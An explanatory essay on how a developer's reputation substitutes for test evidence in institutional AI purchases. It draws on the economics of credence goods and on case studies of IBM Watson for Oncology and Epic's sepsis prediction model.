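# How a developer's reputation substitutes for evidence when institutions adopt AI systems

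## What a developer's reputation can and cannot tell a buyer

Hospitals, law firms and public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that their own staff did not build and often cannot examine. Many of them choose partly by reputation, meaning what they believe about a developer from its past products, size, customers and partners. A buyer can know a developer's reputation well and still have little evidence from tests of the product on offer. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when a seller's reputation is sound evidence of quality. Their answer applies to AI, but less well than it does to consumer goods such as hamburgers or washing machines.

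In January 2026 the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a US body for people who run hospital finances, published a scoring sheet for AI products that includes both the vendor's reputation and test evidence. The *AI Vendor Evaluation Form* has ten criteria, each with a high, medium or low weight. Model performance, clinical validation evidence, data security and cost have a high weight. "Market presence", defined as "Vendor's reputation, customer base, and longevity in the healthcare AI market", has a medium weight, as do regulatory compliance and ease of integration. That ranking seems sensible, but a good score for reputation can make up for a poor one elsewhere, and none of the ten criteria covers a trial on the hospital's own patients.

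The form comes with an invented comparison of three vendors. Vendor B scores highest for market presence (9 out of 10) and lowest for clinical validation (6). The sample write-up calls it "a strong candidate for clinical applications" because of its model performance, where it also scores highest (9). The example doesn't explain how Vendor B earned that performance score with the weakest clinical evidence of the three.

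### Why inspection is not enough

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can find out how good they are. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is a standard case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but never learns whether it needed the new part. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, count medical treatment and the provision of software among the prime examples.

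Whether buyers can learn how good an AI system is by using it depends on whether anyone checks its answers. When a hospital uses a tool to predict which patients will get worse, nurses see its alerts, but they don't see which patients it missed unless someone later reviews the records. If nobody does, the hospital can use the tool for years and know little more about its accuracy than it did on the day of purchase.

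Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, tested what helps people judge an algorithm's advice. Online participants estimated the number of dots in pictures too crowded to count, with help from an algorithm that sampled only the sparse edges of each picture and so guessed far too low. Some participants received an explanation of the method, with the sampled areas marked. They followed the advice less but guessed no better. Others saw the correct answer after each of 16 rounds, and their guesses improved. In an earlier write-up, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, the same team had concluded more bluntly that people in their setting could not verify the algorithm's quality. A vendor can explain its method in a sales meeting, but the hospital has to collect the correct answers itself.

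A market can fail when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this can happen with used cars. Suppose each car is worth between 0 and 2 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, and nobody will pay 1 for it. At any lower price, owners of better cars drop out, and the average car on offer is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

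Akerlof also described how guarantees, licences, chains and brand names keep real markets from this fate. A brand gives customers "a means of retaliation", since disappointed customers will buy less of it later. He added that new products often come out under old brand names, which assures customers of their quality, but that last claim is doubtful for AI.

### How a good name becomes evidence

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain why a buyer might rationally trust a seller's reputation. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. A seller who promises a good product can cheat once by delivering a cheap version at the full price. Buyers then talk to one another, and the seller loses every later sale that depends on trust. An honest seller gives up the one-time gain but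 keeps earning a margin on each future sale. If those margins are worth more than the gain from cheating, honesty is more profitable, and a buyer who can see this has a reason to trust the seller without inspecting anything.

The argument has an awkward consequence. At a price that only just covers costs there is no future margin to lose, so the seller cheats. Trust of this kind therefore costs the buyer something. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a well-known 1983 article, calculated how much. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of making the good version, *c₀* the cost of the worst version that the seller could pass off, and *r* the interest rate over the time between sales. Cheating earns *p* − *c₀* once. Staying honest earns *p* − *c* now and in every later period, which is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/*r* today.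 Honesty wins when

*p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c₀*).

Suppose the good version costs 100 to make, the bad one costs 40, and the interest rate is 5%. The buyer must then pay a premium of 3. If buyers detect bad quality only one time in ten, the effect in Shapiro's model is the same as multiplying the interest rate by ten, and the premium rises to 30. The premium also rises when buyers take longer to notice a fault or go longer between purchases. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of a trait that stays hard to detect after purchase.

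The theory depends on four conditions, and AI makes each harder to meet. Buyers must notice failures, which for a prediction tool takes deliberate checking. They must trace a failure to the seller, but a missed diagnosis can come from the model, the hospital's data, the alert threshold the hospital chose or a doctor who ignored a correct warning. Word must then reach other buyers. Finally, the new product must resemble the old one. Shapiro assumes this in the simplest model, where a seller's reputation today equals the quality of what it sold last time.

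Another assumption in these models is that the seller knows how good the product is and decides whether to cheat. An AI developer often doesn't know how its system will perform in a hospital whose patients and records it has never seen. Even a developer with a strong reputation that it fully intends to protect can be wrong about this. Fear of losing that reputation gives the developer a reason to find out, but it still has to test the system.

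Laboratory evidence fits the worry about credence goods. Dulleck and colleagues ran a market with 936 participants in which sellers could supply too little, supply too much or charge for work they had not done. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little effect on how well the market worked, while making sellers liable for inadequate quality had a large effect. Experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found that reputation did help with experience goods. The credence goods result may not apply fully to hospitals, because they can ask each other about a seller, whereas buyers in the experiment knew only their own history with one.

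### An AI market without reputations

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experimental market for AI systems in which sellers could not build a reputation. The 330 online participants each made ten decisions about skin-cancer images, ten about loan applications and ten about hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%, far worse than a coin toss. The pool changed after every round, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

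Lemons made up three, six or nine of the ten systems. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy rating, which was true but incomplete. Every good system had a high rating, but so did a third of the lemons. Another group had nine lemons but also saw a data-quality rating, which revealed all of them.

People who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when three of the ten systems were bad and underestimated it when six or nine were, and they learned little over the 30 rounds. The accuracy rating didn't change how often people used AI, but it did change which systems they picked. It added about 36 coins per ten-decision task when three systems were lemons and 24 when six were. A correct answer earned 30 coins, so this was roughly one more correct answer per task. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. The gain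 shrank partly because a high rating became a weaker sign of quality. Seven of the eight highly rated systems were good when there were three lemons, but only one of four was good when there were nine.

Caution about AI can also be a mistake. Even participants who could identify the good system with certainty gave it only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins each.

The experiment can't measure what a developer's name is worth, because it named no developers and its participants were lay people playing for very small sums. But a good reputation resembles the experiment's accuracy rating, in that good products tend to have it and some bad ones do too. Its usefulness to a buyer depends on how many bad products have it.

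### Where the trust comes from

Buyers who trust a developer usually base that trust on something more specific than its whole record, such as the firm's other products, an earlier version of the same product, respected partners or customers, or a place on an official list. These kinds of evidence fail in different ways.

Hospitals adopt add-ons such as Epic's sepsis model, which warns of a life-threatening response to infection, because they trust the firm's other products, such as its electronic health record. Keeping records and predicting illness are different skills, so a good record system is limited evidence of a good add-on unless the firm also has an incentive to make the add-on work. In *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, Rasmusen (2012) extends Klein and Leffler's model to this case and finds that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another, but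 only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. The firm then risks losing the old product's profits if the new product fails, but only if customers would abandon the old product in response. A hospital seems unlikely to replace its record system over one weak alert.

An earlier version of the same product is closer to what Shapiro had in mind, and it may be good evidence where little has changed. But a new model version can behave differently from its predecessor even if the name and developer are the same. A developer that retrains a model has to test it again to know how it behaves, whereas a washing machine manufacturer that keeps the same parts and process has some grounds for expecting the same machine.

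When a developer has respected partners and customers, the buyer assumes that someone competent has already examined the system. Perhaps someone has, but each customer may also have relied on the ones before it, so a list of twenty famous customers could reflect only one test, or none. Rogerson (1983) argues in *Reputation and Product Quality* that better firms keep more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied, which is a reason to take a large customer base seriously. This reasoning holds only if customers can tell when they ought to be dissatisfied and are free to leave.

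An official listing is evidence only of what the listing body checked. That might be safety or data security, or just price and contract terms. Under a piggyback contract, for instance, a public body buys on terms that another public body has already negotiated, and the arrangement doesn't require either of them to have measured the system's accuracy.

### What a test would add

External validation tests a system on data from places that had no part in building it. Local validation is the adopting institution's own test on its own cases. Both differ from independent evaluation, which people outside the developer's control design and run; a developer can carry out an external validation itself. In *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the Association of Health Care Journalists contrasts local testing with testing on a generic dataset.

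Suppose a hospital runs an alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The alert flags 60 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. At a second hospital, only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease. If the alert flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients there, it flags 12 of the 20 and 98 of the 980. Its sensitivity is still 60%, but its positive predictive value is only 11%, and staff respond to about eight false alarms for every true case flagged.

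Developers often quote a third figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.80 means the true case gets the higher score in 80 of 100 such pairs. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the disease is or where the hospital sets its alert threshold, so in the example it would be identical at both hospitals. A developer can therefore quote an accurate AUROC to a buyer whose staff will soon learn to ignore the alerts. In practice, sensitivity and AUROC may also fall, because a new hospital can have sicker patients or record its data differently.

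### Other reasons to buy

A purchase from a famous developer doesn't prove that fame sold the product. The product may have been the cheapest option, part of a bundle the buyer already paid for, or the only one that worked with existing software without months of effort. Or the buyer may have had nobody to test the alternatives.

These explanations are hard to separate in US hospital data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the developer of their electronic health record (EHR) system. Among customers of the market-leading EHR developer, 90% used predictive AI, against 50% of other hospitals. Reputation would produce that gap, but so would integration, because the market leader's AI tools are already built into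 its record system. Of the hospitals that used only AI from other companies or built in-house, 73% applied it to billing, compared with 58% of those with AI from their EHR developer. This is some evidence that hospitals look elsewhere for certain tasks rather than simply taking whatever comes with their record system.

The testing figures also complicate the idea that hospitals trust developers blindly. In the same survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had checked all or most. Customers of the market leader were more likely than others to report local testing, though this may only be because they are larger and richer. Small, rural and independent hospitals tested less. University of Minnesota researchers, using the 2023 round of the survey, found less testing both at poorly resourced hospitals and at those that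 relied on external developers. All of these figures are self-reported, and a hospital that ticks "accuracy" may have run a careful local validation or a much more cursory check.

Who made the decision also matters. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, separates an organisation's choice to buy a tool from a professional's choice to use it. Cost or time savings appeared as a factor in four of the ten earlier papers on organisational adoption that it reviews, while a doctor may not use a tool until colleagues endorse it. A hospital's finance department can choose a tool on price, and the medical staff can then trust it because of the developer's name.

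The best evidence that reputation decided a purchase would be that the buyer paid more or accepted a worse fit to get the known developer, or cited the developer's name as the reason at the time. Such evidence is scarce. Lack of staff is a special case because it doesn't really compete with reputation as an explanation. A small hospital with no one to run a local validation still has to choose a system, and it can go by the developer's name without any extra staff.

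## IBM Watson for Oncology

In 2011, IBM's Watson computer system beat Ken Jennings, the most celebrated champion of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), IBM promised a technological revolution and ran an advertisement about it the day after the win. About three years later, IBM began selling hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. The quiz win was poor evidence that this product would work. A quiz question has one right answer, revealed within seconds, whereas cancer doctors often disagree about the right treatment and may wait years to find out how a patient fares.

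Buyers also base their trust on a developer's partners, and IBM's were respected. It worked with two of the most famous cancer hospitals in the United States, on two systems that are easy to confuse. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never reached patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, the product that IBM sold.

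Much of what outsiders know about the commercial product comes from *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), an investigation for the medical news site STAT. Scientific American republished it with a footer dated September 2016, which must be a mistake, because the article discusses events of 2017 and the top of the page is dated 6 September 2017.

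### The Texas project and its audit

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The hospital wanted a system that could read patient records and medical literature and help doctors elsewhere match the care its own specialists gave. The project covered one type of leukaemia at first, then five more, and later lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital switched to Epic's record system, and nobody adapted the Advisor to the new records. IBM stopped supporting the Advisor that September.

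The University of Texas System, to which MD Anderson belongs, published an audit of the project in early 2017. The hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*. The trade magazine CIO reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without board approval. The auditors reviewed six noncompetitive purchases, worth $51.4 million in total, and found that two lacked the required formal justification.

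The auditors examined only contracts and purchasing. They wrote that their report "should not be interpreted as an opinion on the scientific basis" of the system or on its capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. Despite this warning, people sometimes cite the audit as proof that Watson didn't work. The audit records that IBM and the university agreed that the system, after four years of work, was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". This doesn't show whether the technology, the management or the change of record system was to blame.

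Lynda Chin, who led the project until she left MD Anderson in 2015, disputes that it failed. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called it a technical success and an experiment that the hospital should not have had to govern as an IT project. She said the contractors had delivered what they owed, although the details had changed in the 18 months since the contract. The university's chancellor accepted that research goals shift, but he said the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals. IBM also defended the system, saying in a statement to Forbes, quoted by Best Practice AI, that it agreed with experts 90% of the time.

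Chin's defence is reasonable for a research project, but the alliance publicly represented Watson's early work in health care, and other hospitals could easily mistake an experiment at a famous hospital for an endorsement. Chin told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few to show which treatments suit which patients.

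### Where the recommendations came from

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details into Watson for Oncology, which sorted the possible treatments into three groups: "recommended" in green, "for consideration" in orange and "not recommended" in red. The advice came from a couple of dozen doctors at Sloan Kettering, who told IBM's engineers how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. A separate function searched the literature, and the system displayed journal articles in support of its advice, so a user could easily assume that it had derived the advice from the articles.

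Ross and Swetlitz sat in on a bladder cancer training session in which three oncologists and five engineers had to decide what the system should recommend when a cancer persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any of the options, and one doctor complained that this was the hard part, but the group still had to choose colours for the treatments. In later sessions the team would add real cases from Sloan Kettering to reinforce the doctors' preferences, but the system still wouldn't learn from which patients had lived or died.

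Sloan Kettering's doctors were open about this. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, spoke of a "very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. This is a fair case for sharing expert opinion with hospitals that have few experts. But some buyers thought Watson drew on expertise from around the world. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of thoracic oncology said his team described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, believed the database held information on how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

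IBM's statements made the misunderstanding more likely. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its health division, told STAT that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

Buyers had some reason to trust Sloan Kettering's name, since its doctors know a great deal about cancer and software that repeats their opinions carries some of that knowledge. But buyers couldn't infer from the name whether the software repeated those opinions correctly, or whether the practices of a hospital with mostly affluent New York patients would suit patients in Seoul or Copenhagen. IBM said that Sloan Kettering's specialists had validated the product before its release, but Sloan Kettering had also trained it, so this was not the external validation that foreign hospitals needed.

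Sloan Kettering's reputation could then help a third company. Elekta, which sells radiotherapy products, began offering Watson for Oncology alongside its own products. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Elekta teams up with IBM Watson Health*, Elekta said the system's treatment options drew on training from Sloan Kettering's oncologists.

### What hospitals had as evidence

By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. Ross and Swetlitz found that no independent study had examined whether it worked. The research consisted of conference abstracts, and all but one of the studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

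Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who had written a book on medical AI, thought a clinical trial would have been too risky for IBM. He reasoned that hospitals were already buying the product, so a good result would have added little, while a mediocre one would have hurt the whole company. If he is right, IBM's reputation weakened its incentive to test the product. A seller can protect its reputation by making good products, as the economic models assume, but it can also do so by avoiding a test that might go badly.

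Most of the studies measured concordance, meaning how often the system's advice matched what the hospital's doctors had chosen. In December 2016 Manipal Hospitals, an Indian customer, presented one such study of breast cancer, described in ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations*. Customers and IBM staff continued to publish together. Employees of IBM Watson Health and Bumrungrad International Hospital, a customer in Thailand, co-wrote *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021).

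These ties don't make the figures false, and some of the figures were unflattering to Watson. Uhn Lee, who ran the hospital's Watson programme, co-wrote *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), a South Korean study of stomach cancer. In that study, the doctors' choice was among Watson's "recommended" treatments for only 41.5% of the patients.

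The result depended heavily on what counted as a match. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Many studies counted a treatment in the "for consideration" group as agreement, which could double the score or more. Four studies from the review show the effect:

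| Cancer and country | Patients | Match with "recommended" only | Match with either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, India | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Breast, China | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| Lung, China | 310 | 35% | 85% |
| Stomach, South Korea | 65 | 42% | 88% |

Agreement between doctors and Watson for Oncology could also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of cancer treatment. When South Korea's national insurer began paying for a newer class of drugs for advanced bowel cancer, doctors switched to them, but Watson continued to favour older chemotherapy. Agreement fell from 64.2% to 20.3%, so a hospital that relied on the earlier figure would have been misled.

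### Why agreement is not benefit

A concordance study measures how often Watson agrees with a hospital's doctors, which doesn't show whether it would improve treatment. Suppose they agree on 90 patients out of 100. Those 90 would get the same treatment without Watson, so it can save the doctors time but can't improve the treatment. Watson can help the other ten only if it is right and the doctors change their minds. If the doctors change their minds when Watson is wrong, the patients are worse off. The study counts all ten disagreements against Watson without checking who was right. Even perfect agreement would show only that Watson and the doctors choose the same treatments, including any bad ones.

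Measuring benefit would mean comparing patients whose doctors have the system with patients whose doctors don't. A few studies seem to come close, but have problems that make their results hard to interpret. In a Chinese stomach cancer study included in the review, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others, and the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured. But the researchers hadn't assigned patients to follow the advice or not, and patients who are frail or can't afford the recommended drugs may both depart from the advice and die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise a similar problem with a bowel cancer study, in which patients with advanced disease had both lower agreement with Watson and worse survival.

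### The hospital that checked first

Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson for Oncology before deciding whether to buy it. In May 2016 the regional authority that runs the hospital agreed to work with IBM for seven months. *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet* ("Artificial intelligence and innovation in the health service"), a 2017 Danish report by IBM Danmark and Region Hovedstaden, states that the region chose IBM because it saw the company as a leader in AI for health care with plenty of experience of public-private partnerships. The region thus gave IBM's reputation as its reason for choosing the company, though for a trial rather than a purchase.

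Between August and early November 2016, three leading oncologists compared the system's advice with their own on 30 patient cases. They agreed with a treatment the system labelled "recommended" in 8 cases (27%) and with one labelled "for consideration" in another 14. In the remaining 8, they disagreed with the system altogether. Direct matches were most common in lung cancer (7 of 11 cases), and there were none in the 9 bowel cancer cases. The system suggested more FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination, for a patient who had already received 11 rounds of it, even though it had damaged the patient's nerves and the cancer was still progressing.

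Press accounts differ slightly. Ross and Swetlitz put agreement at about 33%, while CPH Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017) reports that at least a third of the suggestions for 31 patients were completely wrong. This discrepancy matters less than the small sample size. Even if the 30 cases were randomly selected from the hospital's patients, the true rate of direct agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

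The small test was still precise enough for the hospital's purpose. The hospital had planned a larger one, perhaps with medical students, but decided it was unnecessary. It did not buy the product, which it judged not yet mature enough for Denmark and probably not for the rest of Europe either. The main reasons it gave were the large differences between American and European treatment guidelines and the system's lack of training on complicated courses of treatment. Leif Panduro Jensen, who headed the cancer centre, told the CPH Post that his side had proposed giving the system the latest European methods and testing it again, but that this didn't seem to fit IBM's plans. According to the official report, IBM would not adapt the product for Denmark without Danish money and the involvement of a Danish treatment centre.

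The Danish figure was 73% when both groups of treatments were counted, slightly above the 69% in the Chinese breast cancer study. The comparison is rough because the mix of cancers was different, but the system may have performed about as well in Copenhagen as in hospitals that were content with it. The Copenhagen doctors judged the system on its first choices and asked why these differed from their own.

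The trial was a local validation but hardly an independent evaluation, because IBM proposed the method and managed the process, and two of the four day-to-day project leaders worked for IBM. The trial still gave the hospital good reason not to buy the product. The project team nevertheless suggested that the region consider a long-term partnership with IBM, possibly on breast screening and diabetes. IBM's reputation seems to have survived the failure of the one product the region had tried, though IBM's role in the project makes it hard to know how far the suggestion reflected the region's own view.

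Dutch hospitals were wary too. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues developed a protocol for testing black-box advisory systems, whose reasoning users can't inspect, and tried it on Watson. They noted that nobody knew whether Watson's advice followed guidelines or was clinically valid in other settings.

### Parachutes and Mongolia

Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy health chief until August 2017, rejected the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial before selling the product. He told STAT that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers because their value is intuitively obvious, and he thought the same of bringing the best information to medical decisions. Doctors do accept many practices without such trials, but a parachute has an enormous effect that anyone can see. If software leads a doctor to choose a slightly worse drug, the patient may do badly without anyone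 suspecting the software. Norden also assumed that Watson for Oncology supplied the best information, but the Danish oncologists had found cases where it didn't.

The product looks much more useful at UB Songdo Hospital in the Mongolian capital, which had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed the system's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, called it incredibly beneficial there. His company was the majority owner of the Mongolian hospital, so he wasn't neutral, but his reasoning is plausible. Patients would otherwise have been treated by generalists with little or no cancer training, and second-hand advice from Sloan Kettering could easily improve on that.

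A small American study in the review by Wu and colleagues supports the idea that less experienced doctors are more easily influenced by the system. Breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson's recommendations 80.8% of the time, whether or not they had seen them. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5% without the advice to 87.9% with it. Patients would benefit only if the advice was right for them, and nobody appears to have measured that in Mongolia. Hospitals without oncologists had the most to gain from the product, but they also had no one to spot a mistake like the repeated FOLFOX.

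### Other reasons to buy it

Neither a low price nor easy integration does much to explain these purchases. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, sometimes plus consulting fees, and linking the system to their medical records was expensive. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering the data by hand.

Some hospitals had practical reasons to adopt Watson. At Manipal, a panel of 20 doctors typically studied its cases for a week, and for every case it discussed, it had no time for five others. An answer in seconds was valuable even if it only confirmed what the panel would have said. Lee, who ran the Korean hospital's programme, argued that AI would inevitably spread through medicine, so "why don't we just start early?" That argument had little to do with Watson itself. A hospital that accepts it still has to pick a supplier, and IBM was an obvious choice after Watson's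 win on *Jeopardy!* and the commercials with Serena Williams.

### Decline and withdrawal

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that IBM's deputy chief health officer had presented the previous summer. According to the STAT report quoted in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product around the world. The slides largely blamed the training, which had used a small number of "synthetic", or invented, cases. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) notes that IBM had said the recommendations were based on data from real patients. So by the summer of 2017, some people at IBM knew much more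 about the product's faults than their customers did.

By July 2018, IBM was giving the number of hospitals as 230. If that figure covers the same product as STAT's earlier count of just over 50, adoption had roughly quadrupled in the ten months after the first investigation appeared. Buyers seem either to have learned of the product's failures slowly or to have adopted it anyway.

Demand eventually weakened. IBM struggled to keep major hospital clients in 2018, laid off health staff that June and lost the head of the division in October, according to Business Insider's *IBM is shuttering its Watson AI tool for drug discovery*. Advisory Board (2021) reported that by July 2021 IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology and was scaling back its whole health business.

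## The Epic sepsis model and its second version

Researchers have tested Epic's sepsis model on far more patients than they have Watson for Oncology, though mostly after hospitals had adopted it. Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, and its sepsis model runs inside those records. In outside tests, the first of the model's two versions often fell short of Epic's own figures, while the second has broadly matched them.

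### How a sepsis alert works

About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection makes the organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs are vague, and doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until later. Hospitals also have an institutional reason to look for help, because US health agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

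Epic's model uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other entries in the patient's record. Every 15 or 20 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for higher risk. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

### How the first version spread

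Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters that took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and keeps the weights small so that the model is less likely to learn quirks of its training data. Every hospital used the same weights.

University of Colorado Health obtained a licence in 2017 and published an early test of the model. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the hospitals' existing early warning score on 8,206 hospitalisations. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the existing score. At a threshold of 5, the model flagged 66% of the sepsis cases, and 44% of its flags were correct.

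That was an improvement on what the hospitals had, but many of the warnings came late. The model typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues noted that the model did not yet run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, so the Colorado result was already slightly below the developer's range. Other hospitals had little more evidence than this. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes researchers who complained that developers' performance documents for such models were confidential and had not been peer-reviewed. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

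Convenience could explain much of this spread. A hospital with Epic's record system already had the data where the model could use it, whereas at Jupiter Medical Center a nurse had to enter data into Watson by hand. A hospital could have adopted the sepsis model without any special faith in Epic's skill at prediction. But if it switched on the alerts without testing them, it was still relying on Epic's word that they worked.

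### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a much larger test in the journal *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used scores the model produced for patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only those from before the onset of sepsis. Their definition of sepsis was similar to those used by Medicare, the federal insurer, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

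The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. Dai and Pratte (2021), writing for the news site 2 Minute Medicine, report the counts at an alert threshold of 6. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Overall, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

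Some press reports mistook the AUROC for the share of correct predictions. Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". At the threshold of 6, the model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly, because most patients had no sepsis and it raised no alert for most of them. But a model that never raised an alert would have been correct 93% of the time, so the share of correct predictions is a poor way to judge a sepsis alert.

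Many of the 843 patients were already receiving treatment. The model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had missed, about 7% of all sepsis cases and one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged. False alarms also burdened staff. One clinician told MedCity News (2021) that the warnings seemed to appear two or three times a day and left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

### Epic's reply

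Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. It said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also argued that the 183 missed patients showed the model's value.

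A later Michigan paper, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), reports that the hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its real alerts and that Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUROC. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them.

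Epic's point about definitions is much better. In its development data, Epic had identified sepsis patients from hospital billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Another outside study, by John Cull and colleagues in 2023, also used billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

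So Epic's figures may have been accurate for what it measured, but that was of little use to a hospital that wanted early warnings. Singh argued that billing practices vary too much between hospitals to show reliably who had sepsis, and that a model trained to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis can't be expected to find the cases they overlook.

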